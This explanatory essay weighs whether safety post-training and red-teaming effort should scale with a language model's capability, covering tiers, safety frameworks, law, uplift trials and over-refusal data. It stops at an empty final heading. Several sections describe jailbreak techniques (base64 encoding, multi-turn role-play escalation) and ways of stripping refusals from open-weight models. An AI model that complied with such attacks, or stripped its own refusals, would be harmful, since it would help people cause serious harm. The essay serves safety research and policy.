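# Should safety post-training effort scale with a model's capability tier?

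## What safety post-training is and what effort means

Safety post-training is the part of a language model's training that shapes how the model responds to harmful, sensitive or risky requests. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to produce text. Developers combine it with red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully so that developers can find and fix the failures. Both activities take staff, data and computing time. Companies now release models of very different sizes, often several in one family, and they have to decide whether the small ones should get as much of this work as the large ones.

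Llama 3.2 1B and Claude Fable 5.2 mark the two ends of the capability range. Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta released in September 2024, has 1.23 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a compressed version uses less than two gigabytes of a phone's memory. Claude Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two open problems in black-hole physics among those the model solved before release.

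Suppose a user asks both models for instructions for making a chemical weapon. Both developers want their model to refuse, but if the refusals fail, the two answers will probably be quite different. Llama 3.2 1B scores 27.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with four answer options, which is close to guessing. Anthropic judged that the frontier model's predecessor could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon (*System Card*, 2026). The frontier model offers more uplift, meaning that it adds more to what the person could already do by other means.

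The two also differ in who controls them after release. Llama 3.2 1B, the weaker model, is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters, run them and alter them, and its developer cannot take it back. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025), which covers another family with a 1-billion-parameter member, describes the release of weights as irreversible. Fable 5.2 runs on servers, where Anthropic can check the traffic and change its checks from week to week.

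### From pretraining to preference training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens. Small models often also learn from larger ones at this stage through distillation, in which the small model trains to match the probabilities that a larger model assigns to each possible next token. For Llama 3.2 1B, Meta used its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as the teachers. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, including a request for a weapon. Developers can make harmful continuations less likely by filtering the pretraining data, as the Gemma team did, but they do most of the work on refusals after pretraining.

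The next step, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same prediction exercise with a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the response the developer wants. Safety examples pair a request for help making a weapon with a refusal, and a request that only sounds alarming with a helpful answer.

In preference training, the developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt and a judgement about which response in each pair is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model to keep the new version from drifting too far. Meta put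 Llama 3.2 through several rounds, each with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (the model generates several answers and only the best ones are used for training) and direct preference optimization.

These methods don't define what a safe response looks like. Developers have usually trained models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it outright. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this works for openly malicious prompts but is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. A biology question, for example, may have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. Their alternative, developed at OpenAI, judges the safety of the output instead of classifying the request.

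### The break-fix cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker, Portet et al., 2024) gives an unusually full account of how Microsoft combined the parts of safety post-training for small models. It describes a "break-fix" cycle that the company ran several times on its Phi-3 models, which have 3.8 billion (small enough to fit on a phone), 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models are old, but the procedure is still a good guide to what the work involves.

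1. The team assembled safety data. It took public datasets, regenerated many of the responses with GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, and wrote further examples of its own.
2. It mixed this data with ordinary preference data and trained on the mixture, in both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.
3. It ran automated safety tests on the resulting versions, along with tests of general quality, and picked the best as release candidates.
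4. A separate red team attacked the candidates.
5. The team sorted the failures from both kinds of testing, wrote new data against them and started again.

The red team simulated two kinds of adversary. The "low-skilled adversary" is a typical chatbot user who asks for harmful content directly. The "intermediate adversary" tries to get around the model's training, for instance by encoding the request in base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) or by pasting in a jailbreak, a prompt that others have already found to defeat refusals. The red team tested both with single prompts and longer conversations. In the conversations, GPT-4 played the low-skilled adversary, while staff played the intermediate one by hand, escalating from innocent questions to harmful ones. The tests covered topics that an ordinary service has to deal with: phishing, hate speech, sexual content, violence,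 bias and false claims about current events.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% fewer harmful responses to a set of the red team's prompts. That team's findings had also guided the new training data, so the reduction is better evidence that Microsoft fixed the failures it knew about than that the models would withstand new attacks. Later tests of Phi-3.5-MoE by fluent speakers of English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch support this interpretation. The model typically refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages, but role-playing over several turns still led it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech.

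AI agents can now do much of this loop without people. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of a failure. It forms hypotheses about which other prompts would trigger the same behavior and writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless test prompts for each hypothesis. Then it retrains the model, up to 30 times in the experiments, and adjusts the mixture of data as it goes. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the agent cut the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) on an outside benchmark from 68% to 42%, with almost no change in general ability.

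In the same work, Llama-3.1-8B easily lost general ability under this kind of training. With the fixed settings the researchers had used for Qwen, its score on a knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. The agent avoided it by giving 85% of the training budget to ordinary data, but the safety gain shrank to a little over two percentage points. Automation therefore reduces the staff time each cycle takes, but a person or an auditing program still has to find the failure first, and the retraining can still damage the model.

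### How developers measure the result

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with, as judged by a person or another model. Some companies publish the refusal rate instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a frontier model, refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If every response other than a refusal counts as compliance, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

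Two attack success rates are comparable only if the prompts and the judging are the same. Prompts that experts wrote to break a model will give a higher rate than a sample of ordinary traffic, and Haider and colleagues warn that their own percentages are high for this reason. The rate also depends on how severe a response must be to count as a failure. In Microsoft's automated tests, GPT-4 scored most responses for severity from 0 to 7. The team counted a response to a jailbreak as a defect at severity 1 or above, but a continuation of harmful text only at 3 or above.

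A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. Developers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means refusing, or needlessly hedging on, a harmless request. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The public test XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and Haider and colleagues ran it on their own models and several others.

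| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Mistral (7B) | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Among these models, the ones that refuse more harmful prompts tend to refuse more harmless ones too, but the size of this tradeoff varies a great deal. Llama 3 Instruct refused more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-mini did and about a tenth as many of the harmless ones. More safety training need not increase over-refusal in the same proportion, but a developer that wants a model to comply with few harmful prompts and refuse few harmless ones has to work on the harmless examples too.

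### Four kinds of effort

"Effort" can mean safety training data and tuning runs, red-teaming for everyday harms, expert tests for catastrophic misuse, or safeguards around the model. A developer can scale any of these with a model's capability and keep the others the same for every model, so the question of whether effort should scale may have a different answer for each.

Safety data and tuning runs change the model itself. The developer has to write or buy examples, spend computing time on training, and check for over-refusal and lost ability. The data can be reused across a model family, so some of this work is done only once. Meta applied the same set of safety measures to Llama 3.2 as to Llama 3, using examples from human contractors together with synthetic ones, and it included borderline prompts to limit needless refusals. Each model still needs its own tuning runs, and the trouble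 with Llama-3.1-8B suggests that settings from one model can fail badly on another of nearly the same size. Less effort here could mean fewer examples, fewer rounds of tuning or less checking.

Red-teaming for everyday harms tests what an ordinary user might get out of a model by asking or persisting. Phi-3's two attackers did this kind of testing. So did the Gemma 3 team, which sent the models many synthetic adversarial prompts in its baseline tests and had human raters mark which answers broke Google's policies. Anthropic tests its frontier models with single requests and long conversations, and has separate evaluations for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, child safety and political bias. Even a weak model can cause everyday harms, for example by writing a cruel message.

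Expert tests for catastrophic misuse assess how the model could help someone attempting a biological, chemical or large cyber attack. They need specialists, and the developer often runs them on a "helpful-only" version, one without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of one exercise with Mythos 5.2, which has the same weights as Fable 5.2. Participants worked on long technical tasks, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 people on that task, 13 said that they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These are informed opinions. The cyber tests give firmer results because testers can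 check whether an exploit works. In expert-led sessions, OpenAI found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chain them into a full compromise.

Developers use tests of this kind to decide how much protection to build, but the tests do not make a model safer. A developer can try to apply the results from one model to another, as Meta did when it applied the results of weapons tests on its 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models to its 1-billion-parameter model.

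Safeguards around a model do not change its parameters. They include classifiers that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, flagged requests to it went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the flagged requests were harmless. Anthropic adjusted the safeguards two months later, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer of these switches on biology questions. Claude Mythos 5, which is available to organizations that Anthropic has vetted, has the same parameters as Fable but looser safeguards.

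A developer has much less control over the safeguards around a model that runs on a phone. Meta offers a small classifier, Llama Guard 3-1B, for devices with little memory and expects app makers to install it or something similar, but anyone who downloads the model's weights can run them without it.

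## How capability tiers are drawn

To scale any of these kinds of effort with capability, a developer first has to sort its models into tiers. It can sort them by parameter count, training compute, scores on general benchmarks, or tests of specific dangerous abilities. Parameter count and training compute are convenient for rules because the developer knows them before testing anything. Tests of dangerous abilities are the most closely related to the harms that worry people, but they also cost the most to run.

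### Parameter count and training compute

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and use the count to estimate roughly how much memory the model needs, and so whether it will run on a phone. But it has become less clear which parameters to count. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4, an open-weight family from 2026, lists the smallest member, E2B, at 2.3 billion "effective" parameters. The total is 5.1 billion with the embeddings, large tables that the model uses only for quick lookups.

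Another member of the family, 26B A4B, is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token, so it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model. But it scores 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science test, while E4B, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, scores 58.6%. A rule for models under 10 billion parameters would cover 26B A4B only if the limit applied to active rather than total parameters.

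Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Llama 3.2 1B this gives 6 × 1.23 billion × 9 trillion, or about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP.

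Training compute is a better guide to capability than size alone because it also reflects how much text the model has seen. But the compute figure for Llama 3.2 1B excludes the training of its two teacher models, even though distillation passed on some of what they had learned. Better data and training methods also let a later model get more out of the same compute. Neither measure accounts for what a model gains after training, when a user can let it reason for longer or connect it to tools.

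### Benchmarks and tests of dangerous capability

General benchmarks measure what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability, so they capture the effects of distillation and better training. But the score also depends on how testers run the model. Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. This uses more computing at run time and often gives better answers from the same parameters. Tools can help just as much. With web search, Gemma 4 26B A4B's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rises from 8.7% to 17.2%.

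Models that differ greatly in capability can also get similar scores on some general measures. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gives ratings from Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which answer. In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B was rated 1451 and Claude Fable 5, the leading model, was rated 1508. Under the formula behind such ratings, people would prefer Fable's answer about 58% of the time. This small gap in ordinary chat is very weak evidence of how the two models compare on a long laboratory or hacking task.

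Tests of dangerous capability measure performance on those tasks directly, but they are slow and can miss abilities that a determined user would draw out. Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models as a result. Google tries to deal with the same problem in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) by testing models with extra run-time computing and with scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

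These tests also cover only the harms the developer chose to test for. A model can fail every test of its ability to help build weapons and still encourage a suicidal user to end their life.

### Gemma 4 E2B against Gemma 3 27B

The Gemma 4 model card compares the new models with Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model with roughly ten times as many parameters as E2B.

| Test | Subject | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
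|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 37.5% | 20.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 44.0% | 29.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 43.4% | 42.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge across many academic fields | 60.0% | 67.6% |

E2B is well ahead of Gemma 3 27B in mathematics and programming, about level in science and behind on broad knowledge. The technical report's results for agents are just as uneven. In a simulated retail job that requires the model to use tools, E2B scores 34.6% and Gemma 3 27B only 6.6%, but in a similar airline job Gemma 3 27B leads by 39% to 31%. On a set of hard command-line tasks, the two models score only 3% and 4%.

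The comparison isn't quite even, because E2B used its thinking mode and Gemma 3 27B doesn't have one. The report also includes tests in which both models answered without thinking, with mixed results. E2B was far better at finding relevant passages in a very long text (50.5% against 8.6%) but far worse at following connections through a large network (4.1 against 32.8). These tests all use long documents, so they don't show how much of E2B's lead in mathematics comes from thinking.

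This matters less for safety work than for a study of training methods, because anyone who downloads E2B can turn on its thinking mode with one setting. The developer needs to know how much help that person can get. With thinking on, E2B gives about as much help with science questions as the older and much larger model did.

The weaker result on MMLU Pro may matter more. A plausible explanation is that a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts, and thinking for longer can't supply the missing ones. If so, small models will catch up sooner on harms that mostly require reasoning, such as writing malicious code, than on harms that require a lot of specialist knowledge. Web search could narrow that difference too.

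### How tiers go out of date

Suppose that in 2025 a developer decided, based on Gemma 3 27B's science score, that models with 20 billion parameters or more needed extra testing in chemistry and biology. About a year later, E2B would have been exempt from the tests despite having the same score, as would Gemma 4 12B, which scored 78.8% on GPQA Diamond. The rule would no longer identify the models it was written to catch.

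Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card match the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card can hold models several times larger than the 10-billion-parameter limit for a small model, since Gemma 4 31B takes up only about 19 gigabytes when compressed. The lag is therefore probably longer for models that run on phones. General benchmarks may also understate the lag for dangerous abilities. E2B has caught up with a mid-sized model from 2025, but its GPQA Diamond score is still about half that of Gemma 4 31B.

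Closed models show the same drift. Claude Haiku is Anthropic's small tier, though the company does not publish parameter counts. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 under the lower of the two safeguard standards that Anthropic then used. A year later, Anthropic (2026) assumes that Haiku 5.5 could substantially help a person with only basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. On four automated tests related to that threshold, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-tier model from the previous generation. A developer that tested Haiku 5.5 lightly because it is a small model would be relying on what was true of earlier small models.

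A developer can handle this drift by running fixed capability tests on each new small model, or by lowering the size limit every year or so. Testing is more work but is less likely to miss a sudden jump in capability.

### How companies define their tiers

Google and Anthropic both define their highest-risk tiers by what a model could help someone do, or could do itself. The April 2026 version of Google's framework has two kinds of level. A model at a critical capability level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional protections. A tracked capability level is lower and is meant to identify significant risks that fall short of severe.

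Under Google's framework, a model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. It reaches the tracked level if there is a material risk of attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google also has critical levels for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its own setting and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

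A model that reaches either kind of level needs protections and an assessment of the remaining risk. At a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable. If a model reaches no level, Google considers its risk acceptable under the framework, though the company's ordinary content policies and tests still apply, including to Gemma.

Google runs its full assessment on a new frontier model before the first outside release. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has become materially more capable, using its size, its origin, the types of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may run the same check on models behind the frontier. The results help Google decide which of these models get the full assessment.

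This is sensible, but it can miss a model that is unusually good at one thing. Haiku 5.5, for example, is well behind Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 overall, but it beat both on one part of a biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. The result was not alarming, because the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. But a check based on average scores would probably have missed this strength.

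Anthropic used to sort its models into AI Safety Levels. Under Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could have the ASL-2 safeguards as long as it was far enough from a set of capability thresholds, and needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards once it had passed one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds instead:

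- The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's model reports call this CB-1.
- The model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind (CB-2).
- People rely heavily on the model in high-stakes settings, and it has enough access and ability that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
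- The model can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI.

The sabotage threshold depends partly on where people use the model, so testing the model alone can't determine whether it crosses the threshold. Two copies of the same model could fall on different sides if one answered customers' questions and the other had wide access inside an AI company.

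For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the danger is under control. It no longer prescribes a numbered level, because it cannot say in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges in the policy, is that developers may have very different ideas of what a good assessment looks like. Phrases such as "significantly help" leave a lot to judgement, and Anthropic has revised the definitions several times. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research in two, and in May 2026 it rewrote the one for new weapons. Anthropic may therefore have held two models to different standards if it assessed them a year apart.

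The categories are also broad. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all count as CB-1, but Opus 5.5 has wider safeguards, which also restrict some biology research that could do either good or harm.

### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have relied much more on compute, since a company can estimate it in advance and a regulator can check it without running the model. The European Union's AI Act has two main thresholds. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider has to document the model, summarize the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models.

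The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its benchmark results, parameter count and number of users.

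Small models are far below the upper line. A model with 10 billion parameters would have to train on about 170 trillion tokens to reach it, more than 18 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.2 1B. By the same approximation, Llama 3.2 1B's training falls below even the lower line.

The EU's Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Compute therefore determines whether the chapter covers a model, and measured capability helps determine how much protection the model needs.

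The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, but the timetable for general-purpose models did not change, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads as a sign of active enforcement.

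California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore have different duties. Anthropic leaves the law's specific definitions out of its July 2026 policy and covers them in a separate compliance document.

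A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in the same way as a fixed size limit. As training methods improve, models below the threshold will be able to do what only models above it could do before, and distillation from a larger model speeds this up. The Commission can change the EU's thresholds, and a California state agency has to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. Until the rules change, small models will stay exempt from the strictest duties, almost regardless of how capable they become.

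### Rules that ignore capability

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which also took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, with no compute threshold. The operator must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind that user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

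The operator of a chatbot app has the same duties whether the app runs on a 3-billion-parameter model or a frontier model. This makes sense for the harm in question, since a lonely teenager can grow attached to a chatbot even if it performs poorly on academic tests. The operator is often not the company that trained the model, but it will find it much easier to comply if the developer has already trained the model to respond well to users in distress.

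The EU has taken a similar approach to some kinds of content. The changes that postponed its high-risk rules also banned AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The bans are based on a system's purpose, so they make no exception for small image models that took little computing to train.

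## The argument that less capable models need less safety work

Some of the legal duties on chatbots apply whatever the model's ability, but most developers' safety frameworks assume that a weaker model needs less protection. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The harm that a model enables depends on its uplift.
2. Uplift rises with the model's capability.
3. Safety work is costly, and a developer has a limited amount to spend on it.
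4. The developer should spend it where it prevents the most harm.

Therefore, small models should get less safety work than frontier models.

The argument is strongest for weapons development and large cyberattacks, which are difficult and have very high stakes. It is much weaker for harms that almost any model can cause.

### What uplift means

Uplift compares what a person can do with a model to what the same person could do without it. For a given person and harmful task,

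uplift = P(success with the model and the baseline tools) − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

where P is a probability. If 5% of novices could complete a task with a search engine, and 8% could complete it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is 3 percentage points. Some researchers report the ratio instead, which here is 1.6.

Whether a less capable model needs less safety work depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026), uses public tools alone as the baseline, in practice an ordinary search engine. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses other open-weight models. Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the best result among 13 models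 and about twice the reference score for human experts. Reflection still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. One of those models, GLM-5.2, had scored 60.7% on the same test.

Hardly any small model would count as dangerous by Reflection's standard, because stronger open models are nearly always available already. But Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a series of open releases could together reach a dangerous level of risk even if each one adds little to the last. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

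Uplift also depends on who uses the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organized groups can combine that information with their existing skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have so much expertise. A small model could therefore offer some uplift to a beginner and none to a specialist.

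Researchers and companies don't use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the think tank RAND, which counts any improvement in human performance, with the UK AI Safety Institute, which looks at harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has sometimes used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that has no human baseline.

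### How researchers test it

The most direct test is a controlled trial in which some participants get the model and others get only the baseline tools. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans for fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group worked without the model, and another had it from the start. A third wrote a plan without it, then used it to revise that plan on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been produced with the model.

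The researchers called uplift "material" only if a measure improved by a statistically significant amount and at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans. A frontier model that Amazon had not yet released met this standard only in the radiological domain, though experts rated at least 19% of the sampled material in every domain as expert-level instruction. A model can apparently give very good instruction without helping people do much better than they would with a search engine. After Amazon trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest.

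*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested physical laboratory work, which written plans leave out. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use frontier models from three companies, and the control group had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the control group, but the group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put their chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the control group, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be zero.

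The effect was much larger on computer-based problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the participants weren't getting the most out of them. Experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of this kind, had often seen the same thing, and most thought participants should have some training or experience with AI before a safety test.

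The two results don't necessarily conflict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests and laboratory work, and a model may supply knowledge far more easily than manual skill. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also describes biological uplift as ambiguous, uneven and specific to the stage of the work. A model that scores twice as high on a biology test may provide much less than twice the uplift.

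None of these trials compared a small model with a large one, so the evidence that uplift rises with capability comes mostly from tests of the models themselves.

### The Safety Gap study

The most useful of these tests for comparing sizes comes from FAR.AI, a safety research organization. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They tested most of the models both as released and with their refusals removed, and estimated each one's danger as

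effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Its questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate comes from a separate set of 1,111 openly dangerous requests, and an automated judge decides whether the model complied with each one.

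The researchers removed refusals in more than one way. The last column below uses their results from fine-tuning on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. All the scores are for biology, and each is the published accuracy multiplied by the published compliance rate.

| Model | Accuracy as released | Score as released | Score with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
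| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84% | 0.18 | 0.77 |

With refusals removed, larger models generally score higher, which is consistent with the argument. In chemistry, Llama's score rises even more steeply, from 0.22 at 1 billion parameters to 0.64 at 405 billion. But much of the increase happens among the small models. A cutoff at 10 billion parameters would put Qwen 7B and Qwen 72B in different tiers, even though their scores are nearly the same.

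Some of the increase also comes from higher compliance rather than greater knowledge. After fine-tuning, Llama 1B complied with 58% of the dangerous biology requests and Llama 405B with 80%. A better method of removing refusals could narrow this compliance gap. When the researchers suppressed refusals by altering the parameters directly, the 1B model's compliance rose to 67% and the 8B model's to 98%.

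On the other hand, the multiple-choice format probably makes small models look more capable than they are. A model that knew nothing would still get about 25% by guessing, and recognizing a correct answer is much easier than writing correct instructions from scratch. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the danger of models that do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. The measure also doesn't subtract what a person could find online, so we can't tell from it whether a score of 0.33 represents any uplift.

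As released, however, Qwen 1.5B scores 0.50, nearly three times as high as Qwen 72B. The smaller model has less knowledge, but it complied with 75% of the dangerous biology requests, compared with 21% for the larger one. It isn't clear whether Alibaba gave its small models less safety training or the same training worked less well on them. Either way, a developer that cuts refusal training because a model has less knowledge may release one that gives ordinary users more help with dangerous requests.

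### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

An attacker with enough money can do more to an open-weight model than remove its refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous such an attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

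They then trained the model as that attacker might, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and improved its use of web search. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI ran these tests to learn whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

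For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

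The answer to the second question was less clear. The fine-tuned model was generally the best of the open models in biology, and on the outside tests it scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search. But Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates the lead. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and released it.

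The study gives some support to the idea that weak general capability limits misuse. Most of the hacking failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and specialist training did little to fix this. A small model that is worse at long tasks would probably run into the same problems sooner.

However, that limit changes as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Anthropic already assumes something close to this about Claude Haiku 5.5, although that is a closed model of unknown size.

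The researchers also fine-tuned only the larger of the two gpt-oss models. Anyone drawing a conclusion about gpt-oss-20b has to assume it is no more dangerous than the larger model.

### What safety work costs

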